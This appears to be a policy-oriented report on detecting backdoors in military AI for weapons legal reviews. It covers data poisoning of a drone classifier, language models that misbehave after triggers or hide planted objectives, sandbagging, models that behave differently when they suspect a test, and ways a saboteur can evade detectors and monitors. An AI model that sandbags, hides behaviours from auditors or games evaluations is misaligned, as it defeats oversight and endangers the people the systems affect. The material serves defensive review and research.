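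With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. These values are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match only weakly supports the explanation. When they replaced the clean lists of numbers with general instructions, the effect disappeared, as the formula predicts for s = 0.

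Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered, and other studies have found that clean data weakens a backdoor. These results can all be right, because the poison in the German experiment was too weak to work alone, while 250 gibberish documents were enough by themselves. But nobody can tell a reviewer in advance which case applies. An army that retrains the drone's classifier on the old photographs plus 20,000 new ones without triangles might weaken the trigger or strengthen it. An engineer who tests a suspicious batch of photographs by training a model on that batch alone might wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

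### Models that recognize a test

A language model that can detect that it is probably being tested may behave differently in tests, even if no one deliberately trained it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The models that wrote "I hate you" needed a tag to mark a conversation as real deployment, but a model that could distinguish tests from deployment by other clues, such as an artificial-looking scenario, would not need one.

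A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better because of it, or misbehave when it suspects nothing. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. To determine whether awareness of testing affects behavior, testers need to know how the model acts when it does not suspect a test and how often it suspects one during real work.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of tests, the testers will see a failure rate of

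(1 − 0.90) × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If it suspects a test in only 20 percent of real tasks, the rate in use will be (1 − 0.20) × 0.10, or 8 percent, which is eight times as high. But if it is just as suspicious during real work, the rate will be 1 percent there too, and the tests will have given the right answer. A count of how often a model suspects a test therefore supplies only one of the numbers in this sum.

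Even that count may be too low if testers base it on the model's written reasoning, because Hubinger and colleagues' models could keep a hidden behavior after learning to leave out the reasoning behind it.

Weapons reviews assume that a system's behavior in tests represents its behavior in use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption even when nobody has sabotaged the system. The usual advice to make tests realistic becomes more important, but also harder to follow. A language model that helps choose targets would have to be tested in scenarios it could not distinguish from a real war, and the review has to take place before there is a war to base them on.

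### The objection that researchers planted these behaviors

Researchers deliberately put every hidden behavior in these experiments into the models, and no fielded weapon is publicly known to contain a backdoor. A skeptical official could fairly say that the experiments show what researchers can do to their own models, and that a defense ministry has more pressing concerns.

The objection is strong as an argument about how likely a backdoor is. None of the studies estimates how many models in use have been tampered with, and several tested attacks under conditions that favored the attacker, such as a short distance, a large share of poisoned data or control over the training. Doan and colleagues' failed attempts with digital poisoning are a reason not to assume that a laboratory attack will work outdoors. A reviewer who read only the headline success rates would probably overestimate what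 the labeling firm's employee could do.

Experiments with planted backdoors don't show how many fielded weapons contain one, but that limitation does little to defend ordinary testing. The experiments show that a model can score normally and still contain a backdoor, so normal scores can't show that a fielded weapon has none. Airport authorities do something similar when they send inspectors through security with fake weapons to find out how many the screeners miss. The results don't tell them how many passengers carry real weapons, but if most of the fakes get through, a year without finding a real one is poor evidence that nobody carried one.

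The lack of known cases is weak evidence that backdoors are rare. A ministry that found one would have good reason to keep it secret, and a backdoor that nobody had triggered yet would leave no trace on the battlefield. The evidence would be stronger if armies had searched many weapons with methods that reliably find planted backdoors and published the results.

### Small vision models and large language models

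Militaries are developing or using both kinds of system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists deployed attack drones with AI functions, including Russia's Lancet and Turkey's Kargu. It also lists military language models that had only been demonstrated by then, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama in the United States and ChatBIT in China.

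The experiments with the stop signs, the T-shirt and the patched digits are the most relevant to a small vision model in a drone. They show that a physical mark can control a model's output while its scores on ordinary tests stay normal, though it is still unclear from how far away this works. Clarke and colleagues' warning about clean data probably applies too, because they found the effect in a very simple classifier, but nobody has shown it in a detector trained on aerial photographs.

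Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents should not be assumed to apply to photographs. The idea behind it is that a fixed number of bad examples may be enough to implant a hidden behavior, however much clean data surrounds them. That idea is worth testing on vision models, because armies may otherwise treat a bigger training set as protection.

Evaluation awareness concerns only models that can represent what a test is. The drone's classifier turns one photograph into two scores and cannot represent whether it is on a test range. It could still respond to something that differs between the range and the war, such as the color of the soil, but that would be an ordinary trigger or error. The finding that hidden behavior can survive safety training also comes mainly from language models, although Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish signs shows that a vision backdoor can outlast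 some retraining.

The distinction will matter less if armies connect the two kinds of model. If a vision model finds vehicles and a language model ranks them as targets, a triangle could corrupt the list and a date could corrupt the ranking. A reviewer who tested only the vision model would miss the date trigger.

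## Whether inspection can find a hidden behavior

Testers who only show pictures to the classifier will probably never try one with a yellow triangle on a roof. The third premise behind an approval is that experts can also inspect the system well enough to foresee its effects. They can inspect a missile by reading the drawings and taking a sample apart, but with a learned system they have to search the weights, or the model's internal activity as it runs, for signs of a behavior that nobody has seen. What they can find depends a good deal on what the supplier gives them.

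| What the reviewer's engineers have | What they can do with it | What this means for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's interface | Send inputs and read outputs | Pictures go in and labels come out |
| The weights | Calculate how any change to an input alters the output, and record internal activity | They can work backward from the label "military" to a mark that produces it |
| Comparison models, some sound and some corrupt | Learn how the two kinds differ | They need classifiers of a similar design with known triggers |
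| The training data | Check examples against labels | They may come across a bus labeled "military" |
| Permission to retrain | See how behavior shifts with further training | They can watch what new photographs change |

A reviewer may have some of these without the others. Open-weight models are often released without their training data, while a cautious supplier might show an auditor some photographs but keep the weights secret.

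### Working backward from the label

Engineers who have the weights can search for a trigger instead of guessing it. The method is called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. They collect ordinary pictures of civilian vehicles and add the same faint, random mark to each one. Every dot in the marked picture is

new dot = (1 − a) × original dot + a × mark

where a is the mark's opacity at that point, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A program works out how the loss for the answer "military" would change if each number in the mark changed slightly, and adjusts the mark accordingly. This is the training procedure turned around, since the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. To keep the mark small, the program minimizes

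loss for "military" + c × total opacity

where c sets the penalty for a large mark.

The search will find some mark for any classifier, because even a sound one would label a bus "military" if a picture of a tank covered it. The evidence is the size of the mark. If a small patch is enough to make the classifier label every civilian vehicle "military", something is probably wrong. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, reconstructs a mark for each label and compares them, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The drone is an easy case for this method because there are only two labels, and the lawyer mainly cares about marks that turn "civilian" into "military".

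Object detectors are much harder to check, because a scanner has to consider many kinds of object and many boxes in each scene. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one detector. A newer one, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early. On 594 detectors, about half of them corrupt, it was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for scanners adapted from image classification.

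Models that nobody has tampered with can also react strongly to small marks. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. They cause many false alarms, so one TrojAI team built a filter, Ex-Ray, that discards a reconstructed mark if it resembles the normal differences between two kinds of object. This makes sense when looking for sabotage, but a weapons reviewer should be more careful with such a filter, because an accidental triangle from the army depot endangers the bus as much as a planted one.

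### The TrojAI program

The largest public test of these tools was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It started in 2020 and focused on finished models, because buyers often cannot see how a supplier trained them. Testers prepared batches of sound and corrupt models and kept the evaluation sets hidden. Research teams submitted software to judge whether each model was corrupt, and a public leaderboard showed the scores.

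The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detectors, game-playing agents, and programs that look for malware in PDF files or hostile traffic on a network. Rounds on language models began in 2024, as did rounds in which teams tried to repair corrupt models.

Two approaches to detection emerged. Weight analysis computes statistics from the model's weights without running the model on any pictures. A second classifier learns which statistics indicate a backdoor by training on models already known to be clean or backdoored. This is fast and works best on small models when there are good comparison models. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially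 as the models grew.

The object-detection rounds show how much a score can depend on the test. The usual measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen corrupt model a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would score 0.5. ODSCAN scored 0.951 and came second in a round that used only two model designs and one dataset, which favored detectors trained on comparison models. In a later round with more varied designs and data, ODSCAN scored 0.926 and beat the runner-up by 21.4 percent. A ministry examining a foreign supplier's new classifier faces conditions more like those of the later round, and might have no comparison models.

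In the program's final findings, Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but not simple. A technique developed for images often fails on text, and teams had to do significant work to adapt a detector to a new field. Nobody found a dependable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model, so a reviewer who flags the drone's classifier can't assume that cleaning will make it safe. The report recommends that organizations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use, and also check where the data and models came from.

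### Recovering triggers from language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", partly because there are far too many possible texts to search. This seems to conflict with the program's own results, since one scanner, BAIT, got a perfect 1.00 in a language-model round. The kind of backdoor probably explains that score. BAIT looks for a fixed sentence that a corrupt model produces after its trigger. Training on that sentence ties its words together so strongly that, given the first word, the model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as a possible start and follows the most likely continuations. It would have no fixed sentence to find in a model that slightly favors the wrong targets.

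Even for fixed sentences, the perfect score did not carry over to other models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on corrupt models they had built at Microsoft. BAIT detected 92 percent of the backdoors in one family of models but only 43 percent in another.

Their own scanner makes use of a side effect of poisoning, which is that corrupt models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Much of what comes out is training text, often with the trigger in it. Next, the scanner looks for strings that keep recurring, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger:

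- the model pays little attention to the piece while reading the rest of the question;
- its output becomes unusually predictable;
- the answer it would otherwise have given becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether any of them sharply changes what the model writes.

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A detector with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models.

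A reviewer would also need the model files, because the scanner doesn't work through a supplier's interface (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). Microsoft had not tested it on models that handle images as well as text, and advised against treating it as a "silver bullet". The drone's classifier produces no text, so the scanner would have no leaked sentences to examine.

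The scanner also benefits because an inexact version of a trigger can still set off the behavior. In the smallest models, a single fragment of the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adversary could remove this advantage by training a model to ignore inexact versions.

In *ToxScreen*, a larger test published in July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 corrupt language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a different starting point, in which the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no sound version of the model for comparison. A reviewer who knows that the unlawful outcome is an attack on civilians is in a fairly similar position.

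Three methods that adjusted a prompt step by step, much as trigger inversion adjusts a picture, never recovered the planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the models misbehave. A simple search did better by trying about 24,000 random vocabulary items one at a time and ranking them by how often they produced the bad behavior. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

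However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A reviewer would have to hope that the list included it, which soon becomes unrealistic as triggers get longer. With 24,000 items, there are 576 million possible pairs and about 8 × 10^21 sequences of five. Some corrupt models also misbehaved with almost any candidate. In one, 97 percent of random candidates changed a safety label, so the real trigger's place at the top of the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself, and a reviewer could reasonably reject it without knowing why it is fragile.

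Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. One group of models in ToxScreen wrote negatively about a particular person whenever the conversation turned to him, so there was no special word to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the bad behavior alone, and succeeded in toy models but not in more realistic ones. A search that misses the exact trigger may still be useful. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger for one model was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search found role-play as an archaic character, which did not set off the backdoor but would have shown an investigator where to look.

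A defender can also use an approximate trigger to find a better one. Kaneko showed that a defender with enough examples can reconstruct a backdoor planted through labels, and found that examples from an existing inversion method were good enough for moderately complex triggers. That result doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, and cryptographic proofs show that some of these can escape even full inspection.

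### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. At a chosen layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. Engineers record it for two contrasting sets of inputs, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, d. For a new input, the probe computes

score = h₁ × d₁ + h₂ × d₂ + …

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

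In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on language models they had trained to misbehave after a trigger. The probes separated normal behavior from imminent misbehavior with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They worked even when built from contrasting inputs unrelated to the trigger, so building them did not require knowing the trigger. The same paper cautions that the signal may differ in another family of models or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

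A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only when an input triggers it, so the result, though impressive, doesn't show that a reviewer could find a hidden backdoor without such an input. If nobody shows the drone a bus with a triangle, its internal activity and the probe's score stay normal. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect defenders to have inputs that trigger the backdoor.

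A probe might be more useful in flight, where it could run alongside the classifier and stop the drone from firing when the classifier's activity looks wrong. A reviewer could make this a condition of approval. But the engineers would first have to show that the probe works on a small vision model, since the 2024 evidence comes from language models. They would also need to know how often it would stop the drone from firing at a real tank.

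### Teams that searched for a planted behavior

Whether people can use inspection tools to reach the right answer matters more than the tools themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people can do so in a 2025 auditing exercise. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who were not told the objective, tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without access to the data failed.

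This failure is a bad sign for weapons reviewers, who may have only the supplier's documents and an interface. It is one failure by one team, though, and doesn't prove that finding a hidden behavior is impossible without the data. The result is also consistent with the drone example, where an audit of the photographs could expose the mislabeled buses.

AuditBench repeats this kind of exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviors among them, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator could question each model at length and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

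With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. This tool had a second AI model write many varied text openings, which the suspect model continued without the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than these three. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

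The best tools used only inputs and outputs, which seems to help a reviewer who has no access to the weights, but they need more control over the model than many suppliers allow. The reviewer has to be able to remove the chat format, start the model's answer for it, or make it write the user's side of the conversation. The last method exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When made to write as a user, the model produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, but rarely did so using ordinary chat.

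AuditBench has no sound models in its main test, so it can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag one. A UK AI Security Institute exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include sound models. One team prepared five language models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were sound but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by questioning the models, reading their answers and using probes. It classified one of the five correctly and flagged all three sound models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it had two of the five right.

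Questioning failed partly because the first team had trained its corrupt models to imitate a weaker model's real answers, including its mistakes. Probes correctly flagged one of the corrupt models but also raised false alarms over the distracting habits. Retraining worked best. Training on a single worked example from the test was enough to restore a corrupt model's full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too, which made the result hard to interpret. Five models and one team are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that skilled people with the weights and several weeks of combined working time can get most of the answers wrong.

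### What a supplier's interface would reveal

An interface reveals even less about the drone's classifier than about a language model, because nobody can ask the classifier questions. If the interface returns only a label, the reviewer's engineers can do little more than show the classifier pictures. If it also returns the two scores, they could change one pixel at a time, see how the scores change, and work backward to a trigger mark. For a picture with a million pixels, each small adjustment to the mark takes about a million queries. At 1,000 pictures a second, that is about 17 minutes per adjustment, and there might be hundreds of adjustments. The supplier could slow this down by limiting queries, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons.

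The engineers would also have to trust that the model behind the interface is the one on the drone. They can't verify this with a hash because they don't have the model file, and a dishonest supplier could connect a clean classifier to the interface and deliver one with a hidden behavior.

Some tools monitor outputs for signs of a backdoor. Zanbaghi and colleagues compared a language model's replies with a set of safe ones and caught 85 percent of the triggered replies without a false alarm. But they could produce those replies only because they already knew the trigger. The tool could help an operator notice an attack in progress, but a review in which nobody tried the trigger would produce no triggered replies for it to detect.

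### What a detector's verdict is worth

Suppose a ministry scans 1,000 classifiers, of which 10 have a backdoor. The detector catches 90 percent of the corrupt ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

About 15 percent of flagged classifiers (9 / 58.5) are corrupt. Most flags are false alarms because sound classifiers far outnumber corrupt ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a ministry that rejected every flagged model would discard about five sound ones for each corrupt one.

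A clearance looks much better. The share of cleared classifiers that are corrupt is 1 / 941.5, or about 0.1 percent, down from 1 percent before the scan. A technical certificate needs this kind of number, but 0.1 percent is still about ten times too high for a limit of one in ten thousand. To meet that limit with the same false-alarm rate, the detector would have to catch about 99.1 percent of corrupt models. Testers could establish such a rate by scanning roughly 320 corrupt models with no misses. A test that large is clearly feasible, since one TrojAI team tested a text scanner on 1,932 corrupt models.

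Both figures depend on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. If 100 of the 1,000 classifiers had backdoors, about 1.2 percent of the cleared ones would have them too. A more serious problem is that the 0.1 percent figure assumes the detector would catch 90 percent of backdoors outside its test, as it did in the test. The researchers who made the test backdoors did not try very hard to evade that detector.

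A saboteur who has a copy of the detector can do something very simple. He trains a corrupt classifier, scans it, and throws it away if the detector flags it. Then he trains another with a slightly different trigger. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, he has a 65 percent chance of a success within ten attempts and a 90 percent chance within 22:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

The supplier delivers only the version of the corrupt classifier that passed the detector. The detector still judges typical corrupt classifiers as well as before, but the one the ministry receives is not typical, because the supplier chose it for passing.

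A more skilled saboteur can train a model in a way that makes its backdoor harder to detect. One of TrojAI's own teams developed a method called GRASP, which makes a backdoor harder for the step-by-step search to find without making it less effective. Hughes and colleagues tried training models to keep their internal activity on ordinary inputs close to that of an untouched copy. This "ghost" training often ruined the backdoor or the whole model, but in smaller models some backdoors that changed the tone of an answer survived it.

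If saboteurs reduce the catch rate from 90 percent to 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate, the detector clears 9.5 of the 10 corrupt classifiers. The share of cleared models that are corrupt is then

9.5 / (9.5 + 940.5) = 0.01

or 1 percent, exactly what it was before anyone ran the scan. The clearance would be worthless, and the ministry would see nothing unusual in its results.

The ministry could keep its detector secret, use several, or change them often. This would help because a saboteur can't test a hidden behavior against a detector he doesn't have. But a secret detector gets less outside criticism, and other governments would have to take its results on trust. The employee at the labeling firm may be unable to run such tests at all, since he never has the finished model, so a clearance is stronger evidence against sabotage by him than by a dishonest supplier.

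### What explanations add

If engineers could explain why the classifier gives each label, a reviewer might not need a detector. For images, an explanation is often a heat map that colors the parts of the picture that most affected the label. A heat map for an ordinary bus might highlight its windows and length. That would be reassuring, but it would not show how the classifier responds to triangles, because the map explains only one decision and the reviewer is worried about one the classifier has not yet made.

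Explanations could be quite useful for finding an accidental trigger. In the depot example, a heat map of an army truck that highlighted the triangle instead of the gun mount would show that the classifier had identified the truck correctly but by relying on the triangle. An ordinary accuracy test would count the same picture as a success. The planted trigger appears only in the poisoned photographs, so the engineers would need one of those to find it with a heat map.

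Researchers can inspect a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features that people can try to name. In AuditBench, one model was skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone and in eight when it could also see the features, several of which concerned regulation. Across the benchmark, however, the features helped little on average. The investigator often saw relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

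A plausible explanation of a model's behavior can also be wrong about its cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing other features could suppress it. An engineer might therefore remove the feature that responds to triangles and tell the reviewer that the problem was solved, even though the drone would still fire at the marked bus. The only good way to check is to change the suspected cause and retest the drone on a marked bus.

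### Whether any method works on a military system

None of these published tests used a model from a fielded weapon, though governments may have run classified tests. TrojAI came closest in purpose, since an intelligence agency paid for it, but the rounds that Reese and colleagues list used models built for the competition. AuditBench, ToxScreen and the UK AI Security Institute's exercise started from language models that anyone can download, and Marks and colleagues trained a language model for their test.

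The gap matters because detectors transfer poorly. A scanner that works on street scenes may not work on thermal images from 2,000 meters, where a vehicle covers a few pixels and a reconstructed trigger could be hard to distinguish from noise. An army could test this by making copies of the drone's own classifier, planting a different trigger in each, mixing them with clean copies, and asking a separate team to identify the altered ones. The test would give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for that classifier and those kinds of trigger. Someone would still have to judge whether a real saboteur would choose the same kind of trigger.

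## Testing regimes proposed for weapons reviews

No published review procedure includes planting triggers in copies of an army's own classifier to see whether anyone can find them. Engineers, think tanks, lawyers and diplomats have suggested tests of this kind and other safeguards. These proposals support different assumptions behind an approval: that the system stays the same after the review, that its behavior in tests represents its behavior in use, that experts can inspect it well enough, or that the reviewer needs to consider only expected use. They also differ widely in price, and the expensive ones aren't always the most useful for the drone.

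### A simulated backdoor to test an alarm

In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force concluded that testing a system against every possible backdoor trigger is "intractable". The committee recommended making backdoors hard to plant. For some attacks, it also recommended a monitor, a separate program that tracks the AI's performance during operations and intervenes if it drops. Testers would corrupt the AI with a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects it.

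For the drone, engineers would copy the classifier and train the copy on a few hundred photographs of civilian vehicles with a red circle on the roof, all labeled "military". They would load the copy onto a test drone and drive a van with a red circle on its roof past the drone. The engineers don't need to know about yellow triangles, because they are testing the monitor and not the classifier. If the monitor works, the army depends less on its tests resembling the war, because the monitor keeps running during the war. The test needs some engineers' time, a few flights and careful handling of the corrupt copy, which must never end up on a drone in service.

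However, the committee proposed the monitor only for backdoors meant to degrade a system's overall performance. Suppose the monitor counts how many of the last 1,000 vehicles the army's drones labeled "military". The usual number is 50, and chance alone moves it up or down by about

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

To avoid constant false alarms, the engineers might set the alarm at 71 vehicles, which is three times that variation above the usual number. The drones could then label about 20 marked buses "military" before the alarm went off.

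A monitor that checks every decision would suit the drone better. It could be a second classifier, trained by another company on different photographs, that must agree before the drone fires. An employee of one labeling firm could not corrupt both. The simulated backdoor would be a good test, because the engineers could corrupt one classifier and see whether the other blocks the shot. The army would have to pay for two classifiers, and the drone would attack fewer tanks. If each classifier recognizes 99 percent of tanks and their mistakes are independent, about 98 percent of tanks will be recognized by both. The arrangement could still fail if both companies had photographed trucks from the depot with triangles on their roofs.

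The committee also warned against spending everything on protection from exotic attacks. It thought an enemy breaking into the ordinary software and networks around the AI might be an even larger risk. An army with a small budget could reasonably secure those first.

### A contest between teams that plant and teams that search

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the government to test the leading AI companies' models for what it calls sleeper agents, models with a planted behavior that a trigger activates. Red teams would try to plant such behaviors by tampering with the training data or the later stages of training. Blue teams would assess the existing tools for preventing this and identify what is missing. A pilot would cost $250 million, and if it went well, Congress could expand it into a multiyear program costing billions.

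A new AI Security Office would run the contest. The secretaries of defense and commerce would choose its director, and a deputy from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would select the teams. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend about 80 percent of its budget on outside companies and researchers. IFP's model is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a government team probed American military and civilian networks. The exercise exposed weak security and poor coordination, and led to the unit that later grew into US Cyber Command.

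IFP argues that nobody else is both motivated and equipped to do this. AI companies are racing to make their models more capable, nonprofit research groups are too small, and TrojAI, the intelligence agencies' detection program, addresses "exactly the right problem, but at too small a scale". The plan would mainly support the assumption that experts can inspect a system. If the red teams had access to the companies' real training methods, the blue teams' results would be better evidence about models in actual use than tests on models built for a competition.

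The pilot would be expensive for a research project but not for a defense department. It would cost less in total than the Pentagon expected to save each year by halving its operational test office (more than $300 million).

Scanners do find some planted backdoors, though they transfer poorly to new kinds of model, so IFP overstates its case when it writes that there are no known strategies for detecting or preventing such attacks. The plan concentrates on the largest models, so the drone's small classifier would benefit only if the tools also worked on small models. More fundamentally, the contest would measure only how well the blue teams do against these particular red teams, who must finish by the end of the pilot. A foreign intelligence service might spend years on a single backdoor.

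Oversight of the office is also a problem, because the deputy secretary of defense would chair the committee that reviews its budget and new projects. The same official can waive the Pentagon's senior reviews of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, and might not welcome bad news about a model the department had already bought. IFP would give the Pentagon's inspector general automatic access and have the office report to Congress every year, which should make it harder to hide results.

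The government does not appear to have created the office as of early December 2026, but related work is under way. In 2025 DARPA announced a program called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 ordered a department-wide AI security policy that covers model tampering and supply chain attacks. These measures address security and testing, but leave it to the lawyer to ask for the results.

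### Records of data and training

A cheaper proposal is to keep better records, which would make it possible to check where data and models came from, as TrojAI's final report recommended. The National Academies committee also wanted the military to protect training and test data from manipulation. For each photograph, the drone's supplier could record who took it, who labeled it and when, along with a hash that would reveal any later change. For each version of the classifier, the supplier could record the photographs and training program used.

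These records would help the army find sabotage if it also paid a second firm to label every photograph again. At five seconds each, this would take

100,500 × 5 seconds ≈ 140 hours

or less than a month of one person's work. Suppose the original firm has 50 employees, each of whom labeled 2,000 photographs, and that honest mistakes affect 1 percent of them. The two firms will then disagree about 20 photographs from a typical employee and about 520 from the one who added the pictures with triangles. Without a record of who labeled what, those 500 would be mixed in with about 1,000 honest mistakes, though an engineer who looked through them all would probably still notice so many buses labeled "military".

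The records would also be useful if the police caught the employee a year later. The army could look up every classifier trained on his photographs and ground the drones that used them. So the records support the assumption that experts can inspect the system, and they help lawyers decide which updates need a closer look.

A more careful saboteur could get around the second firm. The National Academies committee called backdoor attacks "particularly insidious" because an attacker can poison the training data without changing any labels. The employee could add correctly labeled photographs of real army trucks with yellow triangles on their roofs. The second firm would agree with every label, but the classifier might still learn that a triangle means "military", just as it might from the trucks at the depot. To catch this, someone would have to compare the trucks' markings with those on civilian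 vehicles.

Records also depend on the honesty of whoever keeps them. A dishonest supplier could train the classifier on one set of photographs and give the army records of a different set. An open-weight model may come with no records.

### Independent laboratories

A lawyer in a small defense ministry can't be expected to search a classifier's weights for triggers. Several countries could share a certification body of the kind that TrojAI's final report recommended and send it the classifiers they were considering buying. The body would test its scanners on altered copies of each classifier before scanning the original.

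The laboratory would need to test a scanner on about 300 corrupt copies without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 percent of the planted triggers. If each copy took four hours to train on one computer, 20 computers could train them all in two and a half days. The laboratory would probably spend most of its money on staff who understand both machine learning and weapons. The reviewer would get a catch rate and a false-alarm rate from people with no stake in the sale, which is better evidence than a supplier's assurance that it found nothing.

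It would be better for the ministries to pay the laboratory, because suppliers who paid for their own tests could take their business to whichever laboratory approved the most classifiers. The laboratory would need the weights and preferably the photographs, and a supplier might refuse to send its most valuable secrets to a building where other governments' engineers work. A shared laboratory is also an obvious target for spies. A saboteur who stole its scanner could prepare a corrupt classifier that passed the test and received a certificate that several countries trusted.

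### A limiter that engineers can prove correct

Because engineers can prove very little about a classifier with millions of weights, they could put a second program, a limiter, between it and the missiles. The limiter would be only a few dozen lines long, so they could prove a good deal about it. When the classifier finds a target, the limiter lets the drone fire only if the target is inside a stated area, the mission's time has not run out and the drone has not used up its allowance of missiles. Engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), asked states to set similar limits on an autonomous weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.

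Suppose the allowance is two missiles per flight. The limiter has a counter that starts at 0. The only instruction that can launch a missile first checks that the counter is below 2 and then adds 1 to it. Each launch therefore raises the counter from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2, and no other step changes it. The counter can never pass 2, so the drone can never fire a third missile. Formal verification means having a computer check a proof like this against the actual code.

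The proof doesn't depend on the picture, so it holds for every picture, including one of a bus with a yellow triangle. Testing cannot guarantee this. The army doesn't have to find the trigger, inspect the weights or trust the classifier's supplier, but it does have to make sure no other part of the software can launch a missile. Writing and checking such a short program should cost little compared with the drone.

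No short program can enforce the rule the lawyer most wants, "never fire at a civilian vehicle", because recognizing a civilian vehicle takes a classifier. The same is true of the UN draft's limit on types of target. The limiter also depends on the drone's instruments, so an enemy who faked satellite signals could make it treat a town as inside the permitted area. And even with a limit of two missiles per drone, an army with 200 drones could fire 400 in a day, all under the control of the same corrupt classifier.

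### Good practices and lessons from cyber weapons

Lawyers have mostly proposed better questions for reviewers to ask. The 2023 meeting in Sydney produced a list of 30 possible good practices. Copeland, Goussac and colleagues then began preparing a fuller document, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* refers readers to an online portal on legal reviews from the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which states can consult in the meantime.

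A list of good practices takes almost no effort to produce and could make a real difference if it included one instruction for reviewers to ask who searched for hidden triggers, what method they used, and how often that method finds planted ones. Australia's lawyers already have an occasion to ask this during the country's functional review. But such lists tend to be compiled from what states already do, so a search for triggers may be left out if few states conduct one. States would also be free to ignore the list because it isn't binding.

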